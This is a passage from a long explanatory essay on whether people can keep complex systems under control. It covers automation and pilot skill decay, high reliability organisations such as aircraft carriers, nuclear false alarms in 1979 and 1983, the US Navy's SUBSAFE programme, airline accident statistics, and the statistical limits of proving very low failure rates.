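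The pilots had retained their basic flying skills well. On arrival at the airport with both aids off, they strayed from only one of 48 assigned courses. They had more trouble holding their speed, particularly while breaking off a landing. An earlier experiment, published in 1971, also found that well-learned hand-eye skills resist forgetting, while the mental skills needed for instrument flying fade within four months.

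The pilots' mental skills were much weaker in 2014 too. Without the flight management computer, they had to track their position and decide for themselves what came next. Seven of the 16 flew well wide of the point where they should have broken off the landing or misjudged when they had reached it, and six failed to fly the right heading afterwards. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error. The pilots could still operate the older navigation equipment, so they had not simply forgotten which buttons to press.

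The experimenters then introduced three instrument faults and switched off the warnings that normally accompany them. In the first two, other cockpit instruments still gave correct readings, but in the third, every airspeed reading was wrong.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Let the fault mislead them | Diagnosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 of 16 | 11 | 12 left their assigned height | 13 |
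| Compass heading wrong | 15 of 16 | 10 | 6 left their assigned heading | 9 |
| All airspeeds wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 came close to a stall | 15 |

Almost every pilot noticed each fault, and most eventually diagnosed it, but often only after it had misled them. Seven of the 11 pilots who checked the other altimeters still left their assigned height, as did all five who did not check. In the test with false airspeed readings, the kind of fault that began the Air France 447 accident, 14 pilots lowered the nose at the first stall warning, but only five added power. Half the pilots got at least four stall warnings, and one got 13.

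About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. They reported unrelated thoughts 20 percent of the time with full automation and 7 percent of the time with both aids off. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the session tended to get more stall warnings in the airspeed exercise, with a correlation of 0.76.

This is what Bainbridge would have expected, but it is only a correlation among 16 people. Mind-wandering may erode pilots' skills, or pilots whose minds wander may differ from others in some other way that explains the result. The experiment also had no comparison group of pilots who had flown for years without automation. The second pilot worked for the experimenters, who had told him or her not to point out problems or suggest solutions. On a real flight, a good copilot might have caught several of these errors. The results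 describe what one pilot can do without warnings or help, so they understate what an airline crew can do with both.

### When intuition can be trusted

Experts often recognise trouble at once and act correctly without working through the alternatives. Psychologists have long disagreed about how far to trust such intuition. Gary Klein studied fireground commanders and nurses and admired their intuition, while Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors in confident judgments. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein tried to identify where they disagreed and found that they mostly agreed. An intuition is likely to be sound if the environment is regular enough to predict and the person has had enough opportunity to learn its regularities. Learning them requires repeated practice with prompt, clear feedback.

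People can feel equally confident whether their environment meets both conditions or neither. Kahneman and Klein cite an extreme example from the psychologist Robin Hogarth, in which an early twentieth-century physician had a reputation for sensing which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he infected them himself. His feedback was prompt and apparently clear, but he learned the wrong lesson from it because his own actions had produced it. The players who blamed their customers in the beer game had made a similar mistake.

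Ordinary flying meets both conditions. The aircraft responds in a regular way, and the pilot sees the result within seconds, thousands of times a year. Many emergencies meet the first condition but not the second. Stalls follow aerodynamic laws as reliably as normal flight does, but pilots seldom have the chance to learn from them. The pilots in the 2014 experiment had flown an average of 623 hours in the previous year. If a particular fault occurs once in 100,000 flying hours, a pilot flying that much each year will encounter it about once in 160 years.

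Someone can therefore be an expert in one part of a job and nearly a beginner in another, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. The 747 pilots were highly skilled at steering but much less skilled at diagnosing a faulty altimeter. Neither they nor their passengers would normally notice the difference, because pilots have to steer on almost every flight and hardly ever have to diagnose a faulty altimeter. This is a problem for employers who judge an operator's control of a system by years of uneventful service.

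Complex systems can also fail the first condition. A new combination of faults may produce signs that do not point reliably to anything the crew has seen. Practice cannot prepare the crew for that specific combination, but it might teach them to look for other signs instead of relying on any single one.

### Training for variety

Simulators can supply much of the experience that normal operation does not. A crew can practice a once-in-a-century fault twice in a morning and see the result of each response immediately. It is unclear how far such practice carries over to faults that nobody has rehearsed. After the 2013 experiment, Casner advised varying the emergencies and sometimes surprising pilots.

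Landman and her colleagues later tested that idea by training one group of pilots with predictable exercises and another with varied exercises that came without warning. The second group then did better in an unexpected situation, while the two groups did about equally well in situations they could expect.

Some practice that sounds varied may not be varied enough. In the 2014 experiment, seven of the 16 pilots said that their airline at least sometimes had them practise with puzzling instrument readings. They handled the three faults no better than the other pilots did. Casner and his colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse a few familiar failures instead of teaching a general way to handle strange readings. With so few pilots, the experiment could also have missed a moderate benefit from the practice.

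Varied training makes the defender's best argument more plausible, since it is meant to teach one general correction for many different causes. But researchers usually test pilots on new situations related to the ones they have practised, because they want to know whether the lesson carries over. Good results on these tests do not establish that pilots could handle a fault whose correct response differs from everything they have learned, or one that their instruments conceal, as happened to the seven Halden crews, who had no working valve indicator.

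Other researchers object to the way such experiments treat people as the weak part of the system. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies Bainbridge's argument to her own profession. Specialists in human factors, who design work around what people can and cannot do, use procedures, training and automation to reduce variation in how people work. According to the paper, few of these measures would work without that variation, because someone has to adapt them to situations their designers did not foresee. The complicated tube rupture at Halden fits this view, since half the crews found the leaking generator in time by reasoning from the water levels, even though the usual signs were missing.

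Simulator experiments mostly miss such adaptation when it succeeds early, because the experimenter decides when the fault begins and how far it develops. In a real plant, someone might have noticed a worn pump the week before, or called in an extra operator because the shift looked difficult. Experimenters also choose faults for their difficulty, so the error rates are a poor guide to ordinary operation. If one tube rupture in 20 took the complicated form, crews that performed as the Halden crews did would miss the limits in about 9 percent of all ruptures, compared with 7 percent if every rupture were simple. How often the complicated form occurs depends largely on how an organisation maintains its equipment and staffs its shifts, which no experimenter can reproduce in a simulator.

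## Field studies of organisations with few accidents

To learn how maintenance, staffing and daily routine affect safety, researchers have to watch an organisation on days when nothing goes wrong. In the mid-1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, set out to do this. It included Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin, who studied political organisations, and Karlene Roberts, an organisational psychologist. Karl Weick, then at the University of Texas, soon joined them. The group had noticed that some organisations had far fewer accidents than Perrow's theory would suggest, and came to call these high reliability organisations.

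### The Berkeley project

The group chose its sites because they already had good records. *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project* (Bourrier, 2011) lists the US air traffic control system, the electricity operations of the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric, and peacetime flight operations on the aircraft carriers *Enterprise* and *Carl Vinson*. The group later added the utility's Diablo Canyon nuclear power station.

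Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that the project began with a one-day workshop aboard the *Carl Vinson*, where managers from the different organisations decided that they all faced the same challenges. Formal interviews and questionnaires were of little value because the researchers did not yet know what to ask, so they mostly watched people work. They followed the two carriers under four captains, from training off California to the South China Sea.

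La Porte and Paula Consolini found that air traffic control staff worked differently as traffic built up. In quiet periods, controllers followed the rules and their supervisors oversaw them. When a sector became busy, colleagues gathered around the controller's screen to look for conflicts the controller might have missed. At Diablo Canyon, Paul Schulman found more than 4,000 written procedures, which the staff kept revising as they discovered problems.

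Roberts lists several habits that the sites shared. Routine decisions followed the hierarchy, but in emergencies whoever knew most decided, whatever their rank. Managers watched and stepped in only when they saw something about to go wrong. Training was continuous. People sent important information by several routes at once, and the carriers used 20 kinds of communication device.

### One landing on a carrier

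A jet landing on an aircraft carrier has to use a hook under its tail to catch a steel cable stretched across the deck. The cable runs to machines below deck, called arresting-gear engines, which slow the aircraft as it pulls the cable out. The crew has to set these engines for each aircraft's weight and speed. If the setting is too heavy, the cable can tear the hook out, and if it is too light, the aircraft can roll off the end of the deck into the sea.

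*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes how an aircraft carrier's crew avoids mistakes in setting the arresting gear, which stops aircraft as they land. Someone identifies the incoming aircraft over a shared voice channel, and separate teams in different compartments set the gear's four engines by hand. People in the control tower and beside the landing area repeat the settings, and as many as a dozen others around the ship may be listening. An outsider hears only chatter, but experienced listeners react almost instantly to any departure from the routine.

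This redundancy depends on people making their mistakes independently. Suppose a team sets its engine wrongly once in 1,000 landings, and two checkers each miss one error in 30. If their mistakes are independent, a wrong setting gets past both checkers about once in 900,000 landings. But if the tower announces the wrong aircraft, all four teams will set their engines to the wrong figure, and anyone who checks the settings against the announcement will find a match. Rochlin and colleagues note that the Navy therefore has further checks in the tower.

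Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck has the authority and the duty to stop flight operations at once if they see a hazard, because there may be no time to ask an officer. Superiors may criticise the decision later, but they do not punish a mistaken one and often praise a correct one in public. The officer guiding the landing can wave the aircraft off, and the pilot then circles and tries again. Pilots also go to full power as they touch the deck so that they can take off again if the hook misses every cable.

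The crew learns all this mainly at sea. Nearly everyone aboard leaves within about 40 months, and half the officers change every year. Long-serving chief petty officers carry much of the detailed knowledge from ship to ship. Before a deployment the crew spends weeks handling single aircraft, then weeks more on increasingly crowded decks. At any moment, most people aboard are teaching one job while learning another. On one carrier the Navy cut this preparation by two weeks to save money, and the crew had to finish its training during a demanding exercise. The researchers thought the risks were visibly higher.

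Reporting errors is also part of the routine. In a well-known case on the *Carl Vinson*, a sailor reported that he had lost a tool on deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Commanders sent airborne aircraft to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and they commended the sailor at a ceremony the next day. But the Navy did not record every error. If someone corrected a wrong engine setting before it caused harm, no one had to report it, so the researchers could not count how often the checks had been needed.

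In April 1987 the *Enterprise* made its 250,000th landing of this kind. Those landings had required about a million engine settings, and the ship had no recorded loss of an aircraft from a setting error. Experienced staff estimated that the whole US fleet had made six or seven serious setting errors in 20 years, which the researchers converted to about one per million settings. At that rate, a ship would have a 37 percent chance of making a million settings without a serious error, so the *Enterprise* may have been no better than the rest of the fleet. The low error rate across the whole fleet is more impressive than the record of this one ship.

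### Control by an organisation

Rochlin and colleagues thought that probably no one person in the Navy was familiar with all the tasks and connections involved in flight operations. A computer system planned for the *Carl Vinson* ran into this difficulty because it would have needed almost complete knowledge of how the ship worked. One of the researchers tried arranging model aircraft on a replica of the deck and jammed it so badly that, on the real ship, the crew would have had to push a plane overboard.

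By the working test, no single person on the ship had tool-like control of flight operations as a whole. The crew together could usually predict, observe and correct them, because it had more people and time than an ordinary landing needed. Some people's main task was to watch others work. Units normally operated below capacity so that they could take over from one that failed, and many officers could do several jobs besides their own. When an aircraft could circle or divert, everyone had time to correct a mistake. A lone expert with the same knowledge and no way to postpone the landing would have had much less control.

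The carriers also suggest an answer to Perrow's objection that complex, tightly coupled systems need central and local authority at the same time, because their crews switched between the two. But Leveson, Dulac and colleagues point out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that junior sailors could decide only to stop a landing, which almost always made the aircraft safer because there was little other traffic nearby. At a busy airport, a pilot who abandons a landing may fly towards another aircraft taking off from a crossing runway, and several have come dangerously close. Local authority works well when the local action is safe for the rest of the system. Otherwise, the person on the spot needs information about the whole system, or the designers have to separate the runways' traffic beforehand.

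### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, tested the Berkeley group's ideas against Perrow's in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He reduced the group's findings to four conditions: leaders who give safety a high priority, plenty of redundancy, a well-trained workforce with authority to act locally, and learning from mistakes. He then looked for close calls in the records of US nuclear weapons and warning systems. He chose a case that should have favoured the Berkeley group, because American leaders dreaded an accidental nuclear war and spent heavily on preventing one, and none had happened.

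Sagan found many close calls, some of which began with a safety measure. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear. The sabotage alarm set off the wrong signal at Volk Field in Wisconsin, and pilots there prepared to take off in nuclear-armed fighters, believing war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his headlights to stop them.

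In January 1968 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near the US early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. It had been circling to watch the radar, so that commanders would know whether a sudden loss of contact with the radar meant a Soviet attack. None of the bombs produced a nuclear explosion. If one had, commanders could have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber, and might have concluded that the Soviet Union had attacked.

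#### The training tape of 1979

On 9 November 1979, warning screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The National Security Archive, a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents, puts the number of missiles at 1,400. According to a memorandum to President Carter that the Archive has published, the computers automatically passed such warnings to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. People at several sites therefore saw the same attack and could easily have mistaken this for independent confirmation, although all their screens were showing data from one source.

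American forces responded at once. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, says missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. The airborne command post, from which the president would have directed a war, took off without him.

NORAD's staff meanwhile checked with the people who ran the sensors. The satellites had detected no launches and the radar stations no missiles. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says some officials had doubted the warning from the beginning because relations with the Soviet Union were fairly calm. It says leaders decided against retaliation after six minutes, while the National Security Archive says NORAD reached its own conclusion after eight. A missile from Soviet territory would have taken about half an hour to arrive, which left enough time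 to check, but eight minutes would have been most of the warning time for a missile from a submarine near the coast.

The attack shown on the screens came from a training exercise. Accounts differ on how it reached the live system. The Union of Concerned Scientists blames a technician who loaded the wrong tape, UPI (2019) blames a lieutenant colonel, and the National Security Archive describes the apparent cause as routine testing of an overworked computer system. A review board ran tests for four months to find out what had happened. Afterwards, NORAD changed its procedures so that nobody could run training tapes on the main system.

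The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, had warned the Air Force that the new computers had serious problems and recommended replacing them. The Air Force accepted the system anyway in September 1979, two months before the false alarm. GAO's 1981 report, *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, attributes the system's shortcomings to poor management and to an attempt to adapt unsuitable computers.

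Removing the training tapes did not end the false alarms. On 3 June 1980 a faulty computer chip produced another one. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) describes an almost identical warning three days later, when some bomber crews started their engines. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that Defence Secretary Harold Brown told Carter to be prepared for more false alerts but said that "human safeguards" would prevent a crisis. The GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) reports that NORAD had added redundant equipment but was still getting false warnings.

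#### The Soviet alarm of 1983

The Soviet Union had a false alarm that was harder to check. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, computers at a satellite warning centre south of Moscow reported one American missile launch, then four more. Relations between the two countries were very bad, and less than four weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard.

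The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false, although he later said he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even. He expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, and he knew the satellite system was new and had faults. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for rocket flames.

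At NORAD, the false data had entered the system after the sensors, so the staff could disprove the attack by checking what the sensors had detected. Petrov could not do that, because his sensors had produced the false warning. Soviet ground radars could detect missiles only after they had risen above the horizon, so an empty radar screen in the first few minutes was weak evidence against an attack. He had to rely mostly on his knowledge of the system and of how a real attack would look.

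The 1983 alarm is therefore better evidence for the value of an expert operator than the 1979 one. But most of the details come from interviews that Petrov gave years later. His superiors could also have checked other evidence, including radar, before anyone launched a missile, so it is unclear how much depended on him.

#### Why Sagan sided with Perrow

Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the American record better. Redundant equipment had created new ways for the system to fail, as at Thule. Leaders wanted both safety and weapons that crews could launch within minutes, and these aims conflicted. The people who ran the weapons had reasons to keep quiet about mistakes or blame them on individuals, which made it harder for others to learn from those mistakes.

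An earlier incident supports his point about learning. On 28 October 1962, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. They had been running a test tape that simulated such a launch when a satellite appeared over the horizon, and they confused the two. In 1979, NORAD again mistook a simulated attack for a real one. The State Department adviser Marshall Shulman complained afterwards of a "complacency about handling [false alerts] that disturbs me".

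La Porte replied in 1994 with "A Strawman Speaks Up". According to Bourrier, La Porte denied that the two theories were rivals and described his group's research as a follow-up to Perrow's. Perrow disagreed, and suggested the researchers had become too close to the people they were studying to judge them objectively. Rochlin had worried for some time that the word "reliability" would make people think the group was certifying a fixed standard of performance. He would have preferred to call the organisations "reliability-seeking".

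Leveson and colleagues observe that Sagan's close calls could show either that the United States was lucky or that its system was well defended. One way to tell which is to look at what stopped each incident. In 1979, staff checked the warning in time, using sensors and communication lines that the Air Force had provided for that purpose. That looks much more like good defence than luck. At Volk Field, an officer chased the fighters in a car, which nobody had planned for. Sagan's cases are therefore strong evidence that staff couldn't predict how the system would fail, but mixed evidence on whether they could correct a failure in time.

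### Reliability, safety and stable technology

Leveson and colleagues think that both sides of this debate confuse reliability with safety. Equipment is reliable if it keeps meeting its specification, and a system is safe if it does not cause unacceptable losses. A chemical plant can operate reliably while poisoning its neighbours, whereas one that never opens is completely unreliable but very safe. Before the Chernobyl accident, engineers had calculated that reactors of that type would run for an average of 10,000 years between failures.

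The crews of the aircraft carrier *Enterprise* set the arresting gear very reliably, but Dulac and colleagues say that landing on a carrier has a higher accident rate than many other dangerous activities because it is so difficult for the pilot. The Navy could reduce that rate by landing fewer aircraft, only in good weather and only with its best pilots, but it would then be much worse at preparing for war.

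Dulac and colleagues also object to the definition of a highly reliable organisation that Roberts proposed in 1990. She suggested counting how many times an organisation could have failed catastrophically but did not, and calling it highly reliable if the answer was in the tens of thousands. But an analyst can imagine a catastrophe in almost every second of a hazardous operation. Since a day has 86,400 seconds, an organisation could pass this test even if it had an accident every day. Dulac and colleagues recommend comparing accident rates for the same activity over the same period instead.

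Leveson and colleagues also object to the kinds of site that the Berkeley group studied. La Porte and Consolini wrote in 1991 that people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". Leveson and colleagues reply that nobody has such knowledge in most hazardous industries, where the technology is newer and keeps changing. They count only a few major changes to carrier aviation in nearly 75 years, most of them slow. If experts already understand how a technology fails, ordinary safety engineering can remove much of the risk, and others can learn little from the organisation's success about managing a technology that nobody understands as well.

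Rochlin and colleagues describe carriers as less stable. Jets and angled decks forced crews to relearn procedures, with no manual for combining the new equipment and nowhere to practise except at sea. Ships of the same class differed, so crews had to relearn some tasks by trial and error on each one. But these changes affected how crews coordinated their work much more than they affected the basic physics of stopping an aircraft, which engineers understood well. The carriers therefore show that an organisation can manage complicated human interactions, but they provide less evidence about whether it can manage unfamiliar technical failures.

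Safety at these sites was also unusually well protected from competing goals. Air traffic control exists largely to keep aircraft apart, and a peacetime carrier can postpone flying in bad weather without much loss. Most companies, however, have to make and sell something. Before the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, NASA had given shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down the seconds to a construction deadline for the International Space Station. Such reminders make managers less convincing when they say that safety comes first.

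Safety did conflict with other goals on peacetime carriers, though Leveson and colleagues say it didn't. Rochlin and colleagues watched officers argue every day about flying time, maintenance and weapons. They also noted that the Navy packed as many aircraft as possible onto each ship, although a less crowded deck would have been safer. But the carriers had officers with the standing to refuse an excessive demand, which many employees elsewhere lack.

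### Selection and the spread of the label

The Berkeley group decided which organisations were highly reliable before it began its fieldwork. Roberts concedes that most research in the field still selects organisations by their results. A researcher who visits only safe organisations may find that all of them train constantly, but unsafe organisations may train just as much. The group also studied parts of larger organisations, such as flight operations on a ship, so its findings may not apply to the whole organisation.

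Comparing similar sites gives a better idea of which habits matter. *Organizing Maintenance Work At Two American Nuclear Power Plants* (Bourrier, 1996) compares how two stations coordinated hundreds of maintenance jobs while the reactor was shut down for refuelling. One station relied on a planning centre with almost 100 staff, which settled most disagreements between operators and maintenance crews in advance. The other had a planning office of 37 and let the two groups argue with each other directly, which staff found difficult but valued.

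Bourrier had also studied a French nuclear station with few of the habits the Berkeley group described. Its groups had little in common, and managers hardly acknowledged the workers' skill. Workers quietly filled the gaps in the written procedures, partly to protect their autonomy. The station still had an impressive safety record. Some of the Berkeley habits may therefore be unnecessary for safety, at least in a plant with other protections, although three nuclear stations are too few to show which habits those are.

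Other organisations adopted the label much faster than researchers could make such comparisons. The Berkeley group had reserved it for organisations that society did not allow to fail, and never counted NASA among them. Bourrier writes that people now apply it to almost any organisation that poses some risk to the public or the environment. Hospitals adopted it after a 1999 report by the US Institute of Medicine on preventable deaths. Consultants and managers turned the Berkeley group's descriptions into a list of steps for becoming highly reliable, although the group had not set out to give recommendations. An organisation that calls itself highly reliable today may have no better safety record than its competitors.

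A usually reliable organisation can still behave unreliably for a short time. In February 2001 the US submarine *Greeneville*, with civilian guests aboard, surfaced beneath a Japanese training ship and sank it, killing nine people. APSF (2003), the newsletter of an American foundation for patient safety in anaesthesia, reports that two crew members failed to question their captain's actions, although their jobs required them to.

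### SUBSAFE

The US Navy's way of keeping its submarines from sinking depends less on the crew's habits. On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep dive off New England, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy thinks a pipe joint probably failed and sprayed seawater onto electrical equipment, which shut down the reactor. The crew tried to surface by blowing water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but ice apparently blocked the air pipes. Some analysts believe an electrical fault came before any flooding.

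The shipyard already had evidence of bad joints. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told a congressional committee in 2003 that the *Thresher* had about 3,000 brazed joints exposed to sea pressure. During the submarine's last overhaul, the yard tested 145 of them with ultrasound and found 14 percent of those substandard. At that rate, more than 400 of the 3,000 would have been substandard. No crew could have inspected the joints at sea, and this crew's best means of recovery failed.

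The Navy set up its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, within two months. The programme aims only to keep seawater out of the submarine and to make sure that the crew can surface if some gets in. Other Navy programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor.

Engineers first identify the parts that matter for this goal, including the hull, the pipes open to the sea and the system for blowing the ballast tanks. For each part, the shipyard needs recorded evidence, such as a test result or a certificate for the metal. An experienced engineer's opinion is not enough. The Navy does not certify a submarine for unrestricted diving until this evidence is complete. If a worker later opens a certified joint, the yard must document the repair and retest the joint.

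The Navy also divides the authority to approve a submarine. One group manages its cost and schedule, another sets the technical requirements, and a third checks that the work meets them. A manager who is running late cannot waive a requirement alone. Auditors inspect each submarine and the organisations that build and maintain it. Leveson presents SUBSAFE as a model safety programme in her 2011 book *Engineering a Safer World*. The programme is close to the method behind STPA because in both, engineers begin with a hazard and decide what must constrain it.

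On the carriers, safety depended on people noticing small deviations and adapting quickly. SUBSAFE reduces how often a submarine's crew needs to do that. The programme also sets the limits of safe operation before the submarine leaves port, so a captain doesn't have to learn from experience how deep it can go.

Between 1915 and 1963 the US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or about one every three years. Since then it has lost one at sea, the *Scorpion*, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. No submarine with SUBSAFE certification has sunk. The *Scorpion* was not certified, and investigators still disagree about why it sank.

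The long-term average exaggerates the improvement, because many of the early losses involved primitive submarines. The Navy lost three submarines in the 18 years between the end of the Second World War and the start of SUBSAFE. At that rate it would have lost about ten more by now instead of one. Two of these three were the *Cochino*, which sank in 1949 after battery explosions, and the *Stickleback*, which sank in 1958 after a collision. SUBSAFE would probably not have prevented either loss. Nuclear submarines spend less time on the surface and depend less on batteries than earlier submarines, so changes in design and use must account for part of the improvement.

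The Soviet and Russian navies provide only a rough comparison, which cannot isolate SUBSAFE's effect. They lost at least five submarines at sea between 1968 and 2000, but at least four of those accidents began with a fire or an explosion, which SUBSAFE does not cover. Their submarines, crews and shipyards also differed from the US Navy's in many ways.

More direct evidence comes from the *San Francisco*, a certified submarine that nearly sank in January 2005 after running into an undersea mountain at high speed. One sailor died and many others were injured, but the inner hull held, and the crew blew the ballast tanks and reached the surface. SUBSAFE did not prevent the collision, which the Navy blamed on poor navigation. It also did not protect the *Miami*, which the Navy scrapped after a shipyard worker set it on fire in dry dock in 2012.

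## What long accident records can prove

The US Navy loses submarines too rarely for anyone to measure how much SUBSAFE has helped. Airlines make nearly 40 million flights a year, so their statistics can reveal much smaller changes in safety. Those statistics are also the best evidence that people can keep a complex system under control for decades.

### The airline record

Arnold Barnett, a management scientist at MIT, and his former student Jan Reig Torra calculated the risk that a passenger who boards a commercial flight will die on it. MIT News and Fortune (2025) report their results for six periods.

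| Period | Boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

On average, the risk halved about every nine years. The last figure is less certain because it covers only five years, and the pandemic disrupted several of them.

Fatal accidents have also become rarer per flight. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), reports one for every 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, compared with one for every 3.5 million in 2012–2016. At the recent rate, a pilot who makes 500 flights a year for 30 years has about one chance in 370 of being in a fatal accident.

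Single years are much less informative. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, counted ten fatal accidents on scheduled flights in 2024 and four in 2025, and calls the fall a significant achievement. Even if the underlying risk had not changed, chance would produce a split at least that uneven nearly one time in five. ICAO (2025) reported that deaths rose from 72 in 2023 to 296 in 2024. They rose again to 387 in 2025, because one accident killed 260 people.

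Longer periods provide stronger evidence. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) shows that the rate of fatal accidents fell by 60 percent from 2006–2015 to 2016–2025. There were 31 fatal accidents in the later decade and about twice as many in the earlier one, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

Boeing counts three fatal accidents in 2025, ICAO four and IATA eight. IATA includes turboprops, which had four of the eight. Boeing covers only larger jets, and it would count four accidents if it included the Air India 787 that crashed after take-off in June. It leaves that crash out because investigators have not yet classified the cause.

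### Dividing the credit

Aircraft manufacturers credit design with much of the improvement in safety. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts jets into four generations. The second generation's last ten-year average was 1.11 fatal accidents per million flights. The third, which introduced electronic displays and better terrain warnings, now averages 0.14. The fourth, in which computers stop pilots from exceeding safe limits, averages 0.04. According to Airbus' *Accident Rates by Category & Generation*, those limits helped to cut fatal accidents from loss of control by 91 percent, and the fourth generation has had no such accidents in the past decade. That period does not include the earlier loss of Air France 447, a fourth-generation Airbus.

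Boeing's figures suggest that the generation matters less. Over its lifetime, the fourth-generation Airbus A320 family has had 0.07 fatal crashes that destroyed the aircraft per million departures. The 737-600 to 737-900, which Airbus places in the third generation, have had 0.08. The 737 models just before them, also third-generation, have had 0.27. The two third-generation 737 series therefore differ far more from each other than the newer one differs from the A320. The comparison puts the A320 at a disadvantage, since it entered service about ten years before the newer 737s, when flying was more dangerous. Both companies also have a commercial interest in how their aircraft compare.

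Newer jets also tend to fly for richer airlines, with stricter regulators and better airports. According to IATA, jets of African airlines had 5.37 accidents of all kinds per million flights in 2021–2025, while those of North Asian airlines had 0.14. Older aircraft explain some of this 38-fold difference, but maintenance, training, airports and regulation could explain much of it.

Airlines that had passed IATA's safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, against 2.55 for the rest. Part of that gap must come from selection, because a well-run airline is more likely to pass.

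The effect of sharing incident reports is even harder to isolate. The US Commercial Aviation Safety Team, in which regulators and companies study incident data and agree on remedies, claims to have helped cut the risk of death on American airlines by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008. No comparable country went without such remedies, so nobody knows how much of the fall would have happened anyway. The sharing is also incomplete. IATA found that states had properly completed only 63 percent of the reports due on accidents from 2019 to 2023, and only 19 percent in Africa.

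Pilots' skill affects all these figures, but no study has isolated its effect. Better hand-flying probably doesn't explain the recent improvement, because pilots now get less practice at it. Teamwork training, which airlines adopted from around 1980, may have contributed more. But dividing the credit exactly makes little sense when one incident report can lead to a new warning system, a rule requiring it and training in its use. The airline record is strong evidence that an industry can control a complex system, but much weaker evidence about what its operators could do alone.

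Even expert operators need time to correct mistakes. Boeing estimates that landing takes up 1 percent of a typical flight but accounts for 35 percent of fatal accidents, while cruising takes up 57 percent and accounts for 10 percent. Per minute, landing is roughly 200 times as dangerous as cruising. The same crew flies both phases, but near the ground it has only seconds to recover from an error.

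### The rule of three

Airlines can measure their accident rate because they still have accidents. Many operators have had none, and they need to know how much that proves.

Suppose a system has a probability $p$ of failing in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of no failures in $N$ trials is $(1-p)^N$. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean record would occur only 5 percent of the time:

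$$(1-p)^N = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $N\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/300, or 1 percent. A system that fails one time in 100 would complete 300 trials without a failure about 4.9 percent of the time. The true rate may be far below the bound, but the trials alone cannot show that.

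Concorde carried passengers from 1976 until July 2000 without a fatal accident, but it made only about 85,000 flights in that time. That record could rule out only a fatal accident rate worse than one in 28,000 flights, though many people thought Concorde was one of the safest airliners in the world. Then one crashed near Paris, which brought its rate to one in 85,000 flights, about 18 times the average for all jets in Boeing's records since 1959.

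The rule supports even weaker conclusions about individuals. A pilot who retires after 15,000 flights without a fatal accident has shown only that their fatal accident rate is probably below one in 5,000 flights. The industry's rate is over 1,000 times lower. The pilot's record is therefore almost no help in judging whether they are better than average at avoiding fatal accidents, and an employer has to judge that from simulator sessions and smaller errors.

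### One failure in a billion hours

Engineers often require that a critical aircraft system fail catastrophically no more than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this by testing takes 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years if only one unit is tested. All the jets in Boeing's records have flown just under 2 billion hours since 1959. Even if all of them had carried the same computer and it had never failed, the record would be too short to show that the computer met the requirement.

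Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center made the general argument in their 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They used a stricter requirement, one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, and calculated the average wait for a single failure. Testing one unit would take 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 units at once would cut that to 114 years, but they thought testers could rarely afford more than ten.

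Correcting faults as they appear does not avoid the problem. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, programmers removed six bugs from a program, and its failure rate fell from 98 percent of inputs to less than 0.1 percent. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement once 23 bugs had been removed. But each successive bug causes failures more rarely than the last, and finding the twenty-third would take hundreds of thousands of years.

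### When the past is a poor guide

Each correction also creates a new version of the program, and the old version's record applies to it only if the change did no harm. Boeing's 737 had made well over 100 million flights before the company added MCAS to the 737 MAX. Those flights were good evidence about the wings and landing gear, but not about MCAS.

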